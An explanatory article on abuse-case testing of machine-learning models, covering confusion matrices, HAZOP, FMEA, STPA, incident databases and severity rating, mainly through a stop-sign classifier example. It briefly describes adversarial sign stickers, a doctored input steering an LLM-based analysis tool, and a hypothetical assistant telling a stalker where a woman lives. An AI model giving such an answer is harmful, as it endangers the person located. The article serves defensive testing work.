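# Abuse-case testing of machine-learning models: finding and measuring harmful outputs that accuracy scores hide

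## What accuracy on held-out data leaves out, and what an abuse case is

Abuse-case testing evaluates machine-learning models by starting from the harm they could do. Developers describe situations in which a wrong or dangerous output would hurt someone, build tests for those situations, and report the failures separately from the model's overall error rate. The usual method, measuring accuracy on examples held out from training, gives every mistake the same weight. If a car's sign-reading system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, its accuracy falls by the same amount as if it had mistaken one warning sign for another. The term "abuse case" comes from software security, where analysts have used it since the late 1990s.

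### Held-out tests and the confusion matrix

A machine-learning model learns from examples. For a traffic-sign classifier, these are photographs labeled with the correct sign. In a held-out test, developers set some of the photographs aside before training, train the model on the rest, then run it on the ones they set aside and compare its outputs with the labels. Accuracy is the fraction of these outputs that are correct, and the ordinary error rate is the fraction that are wrong, so 99% accuracy means an error rate of 1%.

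Separating training data from test data guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training photographs would score perfectly on them but might fail on new ones. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, and much of the field's competition uses it. For years, researchers tested new techniques on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, and researchers now regard it as essentially solved, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

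Developers can use accuracy on held-out data to estimate fairly precisely how often a model will err on further examples from the same source. If a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test examples, its estimated error rate is 1%, and chance in the choice of examples accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points either way. Developers can also compare two training methods on equal terms. Both uses depend on leaving the test data alone. If a team keeps adjusting its model in response to the held-out score, it fits the model to those particular examples. The score can then keep improving while the true performance does not, according to a post on Google's policy blog.

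A confusion matrix keeps the detail that accuracy discards. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model can output, and each cell holds the number of test examples with that combination. Correct outputs lie on the diagonal. Every other cell is a particular kind of mistake. With only two classes, say "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the four cells have standard names: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP, an alarm with nobody there) and false negatives (FN, a pedestrian the model missed). Accuracy is then

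(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

and a false alarm and a missed pedestrian lower it by the same amount.

To see how much an accuracy score can hide, suppose we test two sign classifiers, A and B, on the same 10,000 photographs: 1,000 of stop signs, 4,500 of signs warning of a bend and 4,500 of signs warning of a bumpy road.

| True sign | Model | Output "stop" | Output "bend" | Output "bumpy road" |
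|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A | 999 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | B | 970 | 15 | 15 |
| Bend | A | 0 | 4,450 | 50 |
| Bend | B | 0 | 4,465 | 35 |
| Bumpy road | A | 0 | 49 | 4,451 |
| Bumpy road | B | 0 | 35 | 4,465 |

Each model makes 100 errors, so each has an accuracy of 99%. But A misses one stop sign and B misses 30. Their other errors confuse one warning sign with another, and the car probably slows down either way. Suppose B's developers halve the mix-ups between warning signs, from 70 to 35, but don't change how it handles stop signs. B's accuracy rises to 99.35%, which ranks it above A, although it still misses 30 of every thousand stop signs.

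### Three averages in one figure

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to three kinds of averaging that happen at once.

Accuracy gives every test item the same weight, so common kinds of items dominate the score and rare kinds barely affect it. If people appear in 2% of a test set's images and the model fails on half of those, the failures lower its accuracy by only one percentage point.

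Accuracy also averages over contexts. The evaluator compares the model's output with the label and ignores anything else in the input. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector, whose score is the same whether or not the image contains pedestrians or cyclists, though a missed sign matters far more when somebody is crossing.

Accuracy also averages over kinds of error, as with models A and B. Mistaking a cat for a dog is trivial, but mistaking a person for an animal is insulting and does real harm even if nobody is physically hurt. Rostamzadeh and colleagues contrast a self-driving car misclassifying a can on the street with the car misclassifying a pedestrian in the same scene.

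Collecting test data closer to the conditions in which people will use the model, as much research tries to do, helps with a different problem. A test set that matched real traffic perfectly would still contain few children running into the road, and it would still count each one the model missed as one error. This is why Rostamzadeh and colleagues object to tying all testing to a distribution, meaning the mix of cases that a data source produces. Theirs is a short workshop paper with no experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often a good score conceals a dangerous model, but its argument is enough to show that the score alone cannot rule this out.

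Safety engineers make a similar complaint. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee in the United States, finds that current machine-learning components "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events". A common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion, while the image classifier that the committee used for comparison got three images in a hundred wrong. The committee does not expect better models alone to close that gap, and looks to additional sensors and safeguards around the model. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case (reported in Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

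### What published evaluations report

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows how far researchers rely on such averages. It covers 200 conference papers, half on language processing and half on computer vision, most of them from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. In 175, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data; 53 used data from a different distribution, and some used both. Accuracy and closely related measures were the most common family of measures, appearing in 76 papers. Only 26 papers gave error bars of any sort. Few broke their results down by subgroup or analysed individual errors.

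The other popular measures do little better at distinguishing types of error. The F1 score, which many researchers prefer when one class is rare, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Swapping the values of FP and FN leaves the score unchanged.

There is a fair defence of these papers. Most of their authors wanted to know whether one learning method beats another, and for that purpose accuracy on data from the same source is a sensible measure. Hutchinson and colleagues grant this. Their worry is about developers who carry the same habit over to a product, where the question is what the model will do to the people around it. Getting from that question to an accuracy figure takes, by their count, six assumptions:

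- only consequences matter;
- the model's surroundings reduce to its inputs and the correct labels;
- the input is irrelevant once the model has produced its output;
- a single number can hold every effect on everyone;
- all failures are equivalent;
- the test data resemble the data in use.

Each assumption leaves one or two "evaluation gaps", for a total of eight gaps. Some are outside the scope of testing, such as whether the developers obtained the training data with consent. The gaps that matter most for harmful outputs come from the assumptions about inputs, failures and test data.

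The assumption that failures are equivalent has a simple mathematical form. If y is the true class and ŷ is the model's output, the output's usefulness is 1 when ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The average usefulness is then the probability that ŷ = y, which is accuracy. Every wrong answer scores 0, regardless of which one the model gave.

Hutchinson and colleagues illustrate the gaps with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantry. Confusing two shapes of pasta is a nuisance, but confusing two products when one contains a dangerous allergen could put the user in hospital. The app may also do worst on uncommon products, which some people buy because of a medical condition. And a test set of well-framed, well-lit photographs is weak evidence of how the app will perform on pictures taken by someone who cannot see the screen.

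Hutchinson and colleagues advise developers to report false positives and false negatives separately when nobody can sensibly compare their harms. In a tumour detector, for example, a false positive leads to an unnecessary biopsy and a false negative to an untreated cancer, and people will disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Where the harms can be compared, developers can give each error a weight. For models with many classes, they should publish the confusion matrix before anyone assigns weights. Reporting separate figures may leave no clear winner between two models. Hutchinson and colleagues accept this, and warn against assuming that one can always rank models from best to worst.

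They describe their survey as small, and it covers only published research, so it cannot show what companies check privately before a release. It also predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. The National Academies committee, which describes the field up to the end of 2024, found that model evaluation still usually concentrates on accuracy at the specific task. The committee wants public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and quantify how severe the harm in each could be.

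### From use cases to abuse cases

Security engineers already had a format for writing down such scenarios. Software designers commonly describe what a system is for through use cases, each an account of one complete interaction, such as a customer withdrawing cash from a machine. In 1999 McDermott and Fox adapted this format to security in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. They defined an abuse case as a description of a type of complete interaction that ends in harm to the system, one of the actors (the people or outside systems taking part), or someone else with a stake in the system.

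An abuse case must be complete, which means the description has to include the resulting harm. For McDermott and Fox, revealing a secret encryption key to someone who should not have it is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read a message or change a record. If the intruder then posts the key on a public website, the description qualifies. By the same standard, a sign classifier's wrong label is only part of an abuse case. The description must also include the car that fails to brake and the cyclist in its path.

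An abuse case also states the harm in terms that users of the system would recognise, and it describes the actor's resources, skills and objectives. McDermott and Fox use the example of a teaching laboratory on the internet. They imagine one attacker who relies on other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours, and another with professional skills and an organisation's backing who may spend 90 days. They suggest using an abuse case as a family of test cases, carried out by a team with the same skills and resources as the actor.

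A misuse case is similar to an abuse case. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2001) defines it as the inverse of a use case, meaning a function that the system should not allow, or a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in separate diagrams, while Sindre and Opdahl draw use and misuse cases together so that a reader can see which ordinary feature an attacker would exploit. In their online shop example, someone can flood the system through the function that registers new customers. The two terms are close enough to treat as one when testing models.

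McDermott and Fox had malicious actors in mind, but others soon extended the idea to harm without malice. Sindre and Opdahl noted that some misuse is accidental, and named safety as a promising further application. Alexander (2003), in *Misuse Cases*, applied the idea to safety with a driving example in which the hostile agent is the weather, which "intends" to make the car skid on ice or wet leaves. He admits that the metaphor may look frivolous, but people are good at reasoning about an opponent's intentions, and he wants engineers to use that skill on brakes and storms as well. Sindre and Opdahl's (2008) review of the method, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, also gives examples for availability, reliability and robustness.

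From here on, "abuse case" means a described interaction with a model whose result harms someone, whether accidentally or intentionally. The term is slightly misleading because it suggests a culprit, and nobody is at fault when the cause is low sun on a road sign.

### Mistakes, altered inputs and harmful correct answers

The broad sense of "abuse case" covers both accidents and attacks, but testers still have to tell them apart. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* uses the traditional distinction between safety, which means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security, which means protecting the system from harm by its surroundings. Abuse cases for models include both safety and security problems, and they arise in three situations.

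In an honest mistake, nobody is trying to make the model fail. For example, glare washes out a stop sign, the classifier labels it a speed limit sign, and the car doesn't stop. The yearly harm from such mistakes depends partly on how often drivers meet such glare, which developers can try to measure.

An altered input is one that somebody has changed in order to cause a mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) is an early report of the problem. The right answer for an altered stop sign is still "stop", so a tester scores the output exactly as before. But a low failure rate is less reassuring than it would be for errors caused by weather, because an attacker searches for the classifier's weak spots and may need only one sticker pattern that works, even if thousands of others fail. A vandal who sprays a sign without thinking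 of self-driving cars has also changed the input, but did not intend a misreading, so that case belongs with the honest mistakes.

The remaining situation involves no factual error. A stalker gives an AI assistant a woman's holiday photographs and asks where she lives, and the assistant names the right street. A held-out test of how well the model locates photographs would count that answer as correct, and so would a confusion matrix. A tester should require a refusal here. Someone who asks the same question to identify a house in an old family album should get an answer, so the test description has to include who is asking and why, much as McDermott and Fox asked for the actor's objectives.

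## Finding the situations in which a wrong output does harm

A team can begin looking for abuse cases as soon as it knows what a model is for, even before training it. The quickest method needs only a list of intended uses. Other methods need a diagram of the system, records of past incidents, or time with the people the model will affect. The methods find many of the same cases, but each tends to find some that the others miss.

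### Turning each intended use around

For each intended use, the team asks who or what acts on the model's output, what they do when it is wrong, and who gets hurt. With the sign classifier, the car's speed controller acts on the output, so a misread stop sign endangers anyone crossing the junction. The reverse error is a separate case, in which the classifier reports a stop sign where there is none, the car brakes hard on a fast road, and the driver behind runs into it. Both cases change if the output goes to a dashboard display instead, because a driver who has seen the real sign can ignore the display.

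Alexander describes two ways of finding such cases. One is to walk through a use case and ask at each step whether anything could go wrong, which is effective but won't find everything. The other, which he sometimes finds more powerful, is to invent an opponent and work out how each side would respond to the other. For example, a driver locks the car, a thief breaks in and shorts the ignition, and the designers then add a lock on the transmission or a digital code in the key. The same method works when there is no opponent. If developers guard against misread signs by checking each label against a map of known stop signs, the next case to consider is a temporary stop sign at roadworks, which isn't on the map.

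Teams that run out of ideas can borrow questions. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, wrote a set for security reviews of Microsoft's products. Much of it concerns attackers who tamper with training data or steal a model, but several questions also bring out harm to users:

- Which actions of the model or product could hurt customers, online or physically?
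- What does a false positive look like, and what is the impact of a false negative?
- If outputs are wrong but trigger no error report, how would the team know?
- What would make the model return a result that locks out legitimate users?
- What does trolling look like for this product?
- Which attacks on similar products have been in the news, and what would they do here?

The question about unreported errors suits the sign classifier well, because misreading a stop sign doesn't crash the software and leaves an ordinary-looking label in the log. The question about locking people out is less obvious. Marshall and colleagues give the example of trolls who misuse a word until an automated system bans it, and the ban then shuts out users whose names match the word.

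Inverting a model's uses makes it easy to find consequences, such as a car misreading a stop sign, but not their causes. Few people will think of low sun shining through a fence and casting stripes across the sign, and a tester needs that kind of detail to know which photographs to collect.

### HAZOP and the checklist for computer vision

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a systematic search for such conditions. Engineers in the process industries have used it since the 1970s, according to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016). A team divides a system into parts, lists the parameters that describe each part, and combines every parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". In a chemical plant, the team would combine "flow" with "reverse" and ask what happens if liquid runs backwards through a pipe.

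In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) carried out the first extensive HAZOP for computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, reflects off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every stage. The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each has its own parameters, 52 in total. The medium's parameters are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close" and "faster", to the seven standard ones.

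Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. For each one, the contributors tried to think of a meaning, worked out its consequences, and asked whether these would make the system perform worse. At least three authors covered each location, and the group compared and discussed the results. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the group ended up with 947 entries after a year's work. Here are four of them, each with a stop-sign case a team could derive from it.

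| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard | Possible stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposure of lit objects | Low sun bleaches the face of the sign |
| Object, texture | No | The object looks uniform | No reliable points to match | Snow leaves a blank white octagon |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | Confusion between individual objects | The car assigns one lane's sign to another lane |
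| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Underexposure hides details | The lettering disappears at dusk |

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine existing test data for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task, could not settle 106 by looking at the existing test data, and kept 289. They then searched three standard datasets for at least one example of each remaining hazard. The 2006 Middlebury dataset, with 26 pairs of indoor images, contained 34 of the 289 (12%). The 2014 version, with 23 pairs, contained 57 (20%). KITTI, with 194 pairs recorded on streets, contained the most, at 76 (26%). Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or objects hiding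 one another. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three datasets, although the task specification included snow, fog and rain.

Experts can be wrong about what is difficult for an algorithm, so the group tested whether the hazards led to more errors. They outlined the image areas that contained each hazard and ran six stereo algorithms, counting a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift between the two images was off by more than two pixels. On the Middlebury datasets, the error rate in the outlined areas was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole image. As a control, the group placed boxes of the same size at random. The error rate in these boxes was about the same as for the whole image, so the higher rate in the outlined areas was mainly due to their content rather than their size.

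The check is weakest for KITTI, the dataset closest to driving. Its true distances come from a laser scanner, which struggles with the same reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials as cameras do. True values exist for 46% of KITTI's pixels but only 37% of those in the marked areas, so the comparison probably missed some of the worst errors. The ratios varied widely, from 1.05 to 2.23. The study also had no comparison group of experts marking difficult areas without the checklist, so it is unclear how much the year's work added to ordinary expertise.

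The scanner's trouble matters for cars too, because developers often add a laser sensor (LiDAR) as a backup for the camera. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues) extends the checklist to LiDAR. Five experts wrote 136 entries, each tied to a known hazard for stereo cameras. The group then searched about 41,000 frames of a public driving dataset for moments when both sensors failed. Software flagged particles in the camera image in 639 frames, often spray from cars on wet motorways, and the LiDAR data was badly degraded in 181 of these. Of 2,691 frames flagged as overexposed, only four showed strong LiDAR degradation, and in many of the others the overexposed area was bright sky. A team that relies on LiDAR to catch the camera's mistakes should therefore write an abuse case for spray.

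*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* warns that the results of a HAZOP depend on the analysts, the guide words and where the team draws the system boundary, and that the number of combinations can become very large. The computer-vision checklist lists only conditions that make algorithms perform worse, without the harms that could follow. Glare on a shop sign fits an entry as well as glare on a stop sign does, so the team has to connect each hazard to an intended use to see whether anyone could get hurt.

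HAZOP has a deeper limit. It assumes, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) states, that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent. When the assistant tells a stalker where a woman lives, it is locating a photograph as its designers intended, so no guide word applied to the camera or the algorithm will lead a team to that case.

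### Component failures and unsafe control actions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Analysts list what each part is supposed to do and how it could fail, then the effect and cause of each failure and a control that would detect it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, sort failures by whether a function is lost, works only partially, exceeds its purpose or does something unintended. A worksheet for the function "label the sign ahead" might begin like this:

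| Type | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No label at all | The car ignores a stop sign | Dirt on the lens | Automatic check of image quality |
| Partial | Distant signs go unnoticed | The car brakes late and hard | Few distant signs in the training photographs | Separate test results by distance |
| Exceeding | A red advertisement gets the label "stop" | The car brakes without reason | Few advertisements in the training photographs | Test drives on roads without stop signs |
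| Unintended | The label comes from a side road's sign | The car stops on the main road | The classifier ignores the sign's direction | Comparison with a map |

In FMEA, the analysts also score the rows to rank them. The method is thorough for parts of the system that the team already understands, and a ready-made list of risks can help to fill in the rows. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes 78 security risks, most of them grouped under nine components of a generic system, from raw data to outputs. But as Alexander points out, FMEA does not help with failures that nobody has imagined. It also requires more knowledge of the system at the start than HAZOP does, which is one reason Zendel and Murschitz's group chose HAZOP.

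System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains its four steps. First, analysts list the stakeholders, what each could lose, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the people and components that give commands and receive feedback. Third, for each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. Fourth, they look for reasons these failures might happen.

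For the car, the loss is an injury, the hazard is entering a junction without right of way, and the command is to brake. Suppose the car starts braking for a stop sign, a van then hides the sign, and the controller releases the brakes. The classifier labelled every image correctly, because no sign was visible in the later ones. An analyst could easily miss this case when filling in an FMEA worksheet for the classifier, but would find it by applying the prompt "cut short" to the brake command.

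Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product for professional artists. They analysed the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product. FMEA found 22, 14 and 11 failure modes in these respectively, and STPA found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed filters that removed too much or too little, including a language filter that might discard new English words it didn't recognise. These words would often come from marginalised groups, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as safety staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

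The similar totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The same researcher led all the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and the group describes the work as a proof of concept. The group also warns that the results depend heavily on how the analyst maps the system. Practitioners seem to like starting from harms. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists this among the features they valued in STPA, which became the basis of a hazard analysis designed for AI.

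FMEA and STPA are hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which have no fixed use to analyse. The practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) welcomed the structure that both methods offer, but doubted that either would work for a model with no defined application or with many. Analysts can instead examine one application at a time, as Hong and colleagues did for a ChatGPT assistant that recommends hiking trails. They found, among other hazards, that the assistant could recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. Everything it said about the trail might be accurate, and a family could still walk into a storm.

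*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Besides wrong answers, its failure modes include tools timing out, tool interfaces changing, agents planning badly, and agents failing to communicate with each other. The analysis also covers the surrounding organisation, including people who trust automated output too readily or don't know who to report a problem to.

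### Records of past incidents

An incident database can supply cases that nobody on the team would have imagined. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor also lists hazards, defined as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two databases. A team can look for incidents involving similar products and check which of the same conditions hold for its own. One incident may yield several abuse cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) codes each incident with up to two harms and as many failure modes as apply.

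Relevant incidents can be hard to find because a useful precedent may come from a different industry. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that ranks 2,034 incidents by their relevance to a new product. It compares the wording of the descriptions and features such as the type of technology, the users and the form of the output. A language model acting as judge preferred its recommendations to those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons. When 21 people familiar with AI tried the system, they pointed out missing criteria, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. After the developers added 13 such features, the figure rose to 91.4%. A language model had also labelled the training data for relevance, so these win rates mostly measure agreement with such models and don't show that a team using the system would find more real dangers.

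*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,863 risks that developers described in their models' documentation with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations, while researchers concentrated on governance and effects on society. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but neither group gave them much attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that both kinds of harm depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict from the model alone. If they are right, a team that has finished its HAZOP or FMEA should then ask how people might deliberately misuse the model.

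Both sides of this comparison are selective. Of about 461,000 model descriptions, only 2,672 had a section on risks that wasn't a copy of another, so the developers' list reflects the few who wrote their own. The incidents come from public reports, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two most prominent databases rely mainly on news and trade media. Fraud with a faked voice is newsworthy, but a screening program that rejects qualified applicants may never come to light, because the applicants don't learn why they failed.

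For the same reason, incident counts are a poor guide to exposure, or how often a situation arises in real use. They also depend on editorial choices. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the OECD's monitor tends to capture composite stories alongside single events, and that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Findings about harm also depend on whose harm is studied. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined reported failures of language-model applications from the standpoint of the companies deploying them and found that the most common harm to the organisation was damage to its reputation, though the people using those applications might have put a different harm first.

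### Affected people and domain experts

The team can also ask those people directly, once it has worked out who they are. *ECHO* (Tantalaki and Vakali, 2025) separates active stakeholders, who build a system or influence its results, from passive ones, who are only affected by it. For a program that screens job candidates, the developers are active and the applicants passive. The sign classifier's passive stakeholders include cyclists, pedestrians and the driver behind the car.

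Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate image generators. Both groups cared about efficiency and reputation, but only the artists raised creativity and access to artistic tools. The researchers then included the loss of each in their STPA. If they had spoken only to developers, their analysis would have started from a shorter list of harms.

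Domain experts know how things work where the model will operate. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in which these experts help assess how a failure would affect the whole application. For a model that recognizes road signs, a maintenance worker could tell the team that crews sometimes cover a permanent stop sign during roadworks, and that the cover may slip.

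Online comments are a quicker substitute for workshops. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a classification of AI harms from Reddit discussions. According to the paper, Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the results probably underrepresent harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities.

How a team asks also affects what it hears. In an experiment reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), one group of participants named possible harms without a story, a second read stories about the technology, and a third also discussed the stories interactively. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm and measured their spread with Shannon entropy,

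H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. Entropy is zero if all the answers are of one type and about 4.09 if they are spread evenly over all 17. It was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for those who discussed the stories. That is as much variety as an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types respectively. In the control group, 79% of answers concerned health, loss of a service or privacy. Political harms and violence aided by technology came up only in the discussion group. The measure captures variety and ignores whether a harm is likely or serious, but variety is what a team wants at this stage.

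### Lists written by language models

Language models can produce long lists of harms cheaply. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout their analysis of the trail recommender. They listed 20 stakeholders and 145 possible losses, from which the model generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With the model's help, the researchers merged these into 50 hazards, and they designed safeguards for three. They report finding hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated. They also found that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, and they worry that developers will rely on the model instead of their own judgement. Some of the 50 hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are far from being abuse cases.

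The evidence on quality is thin but fairly encouraging. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) had language models draft unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them, and a human expert found most of the drafts correct and useful. This result provides little evidence about what the models left out, which matters more than the quality of the drafts when the purpose is to find unexpected cases.

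Models asked to list possible harms may also miss those their sources leave out. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared general instruction-following models with models trained further on harms reported by 266 news sites in 30 countries. A small model with this training produced descriptions of harms similar in quality to those of a larger model. But a model trained on news reports probably misses harms the news doesn't report, so its list is not an independent check on an incident database.

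The tool itself can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. The unsafe actions it identifies include sending out a report with unresolved validation errors and letting a doctored system description steer the analysis. Teams can reduce these risks by recording the model version and prompts, and by having a person confirm each case before it enters the list. It also helps if people write their own cases before they see the model's, because a long, fluent list can make further thought seem unnecessary.

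### Whether the list can ever be complete

All these methods can miss a dangerous case that nobody listed. A HAZOP can be exhaustive only in that the analysts consider every combination of the parameters and guide words they chose. They may leave out a parameter or fail to see what a combination could mean. Zendel and Murschitz's group say that their list is not final, and they expect to add lessons from testing and from systems in use.

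Two teams that search independently can estimate how many cases they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 cases and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all the cases there are. That implies a total of about 60, of which the teams have found 50. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals they catch again. But two teams of engineers with similar training will tend to think of the same cases and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method is therefore better at showing that many cases remain than at showing that few do.

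Coverage is the share of the listed hazards applicable to the task that have at least one example in the test set. For KITTI this was 76 out of 289, or 26%. If all 106 undecided entries had turned out to apply, with no further examples in the images, coverage would have been 19%. Splitting one hazard into three, or merging three into one, also changes the figure. Coverage is therefore much more useful for comparing test sets against the same list than for comparing products whose teams wrote their own lists.

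When coverage is low, the list of missing hazards shows the team what to collect next. High coverage is easier to misread, because a single photograph of a stop sign in fog counts as covering fog, even if the classifier gets the sign wrong and the test set has no photographs of fog at night. Coverage also weights every hazard equally, as accuracy does with errors, so a test set could reach 95% coverage and still lack the condition most likely to kill someone.

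The scope of the list also needs checking. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares security experts' list of risks for language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. The list concerns weaknesses in language models, so more than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside its scope, including misidentification by facial recognition and discrimination by hiring tools. A company that used the list for a product combining a chatbot with facial recognition could cover every item and still have no test for a false face match.

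Smith and colleagues ask assessors to report what they could not assess and the risk this leaves. A team can do the same for its list of abuse cases by recording which uses, groups of people and conditions it left out, and why. For the sign classifier, the team might record that it considered no roads outside Europe and consulted no cyclists.

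## Rating how bad each failure would be

A list of abuse cases may include both a missed stop sign and a speed limit misread by 10 km/h. The team should decide how much worse one is than the other before testing the model, because once the results are in, everyone knows which ratings would help it pass. If the classifier missed 30 stop signs, someone might argue for a lower rating because most of those junctions were empty. That argument may sound reasonable, but nobody would have thought of it if the classifier had missed none.

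Testing will still turn up failures that nobody rated in advance. For these, the team can use raters who don't know which model failed or how often. It can also let reviewers raise a provisional score but not lower it. Anthropic, an AI developer, proposed this rule in 2026 for grading ways around its models' safeguards, with a formula setting the provisional score.

### What to rate, and who should rate it

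Suppose a self-driving car's classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit 50", the car drives through the junction, and a cyclist breaks a leg. A rater could grade the output, the action or the injury. Grading the output is simplest, but the danger of a wrong label depends on the system that uses it. Grading the injury makes the rating depend on luck, because the same error at an empty junction hurts nobody. Grading the action by the injuries it could plausibly cause makes more sense for most abuse cases.

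"Plausibly" needs a limit, since almost any error could kill someone if enough else went wrong. One method in ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets the limit at 10%, using a medical scale that grades injuries from 1 to 6. A failure belongs in the highest severity class, S3, if the crash would have more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6. Otherwise, it belongs in S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or above is more than 10%, and in S1 if the chance of any injury is more than 10%. All other failures are S0. These are the chances of injury once the car has crashed, so raters can estimate them without knowing how often the model fails.

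The raters should include people who study crashes, because the engineers who built the classifier may know little about what a side impact at 50 km/h does to a cyclist. They should also include people whom the failures would harm. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, cites earlier research in which people closer to a social group judged harms against that group to be more severe.

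Severity ratings also depend on whose harm the question asks about. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, about 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. The instructions therefore have to say whose harm the rater should imagine.

### Probability times severity

Severity alone doesn't tell a team where to spend its effort, because a terrible failure may be almost impossible. The usual remedy is to multiply:

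risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm.

The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of these two quantities but doesn't specify how to combine them (European Commission, *Article 3*).

ISO 26262 uses three ratings instead. Severity runs from S0 to S3. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability describes how well people, including the driver and anyone near the car, can control the hazard. It runs from C0, for hazards they can generally control, to C3, for those they can hardly control or not at all.

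A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. When every rating is at least 1, their sum gives the same result. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C, 10 means D, and anything lower means QM.

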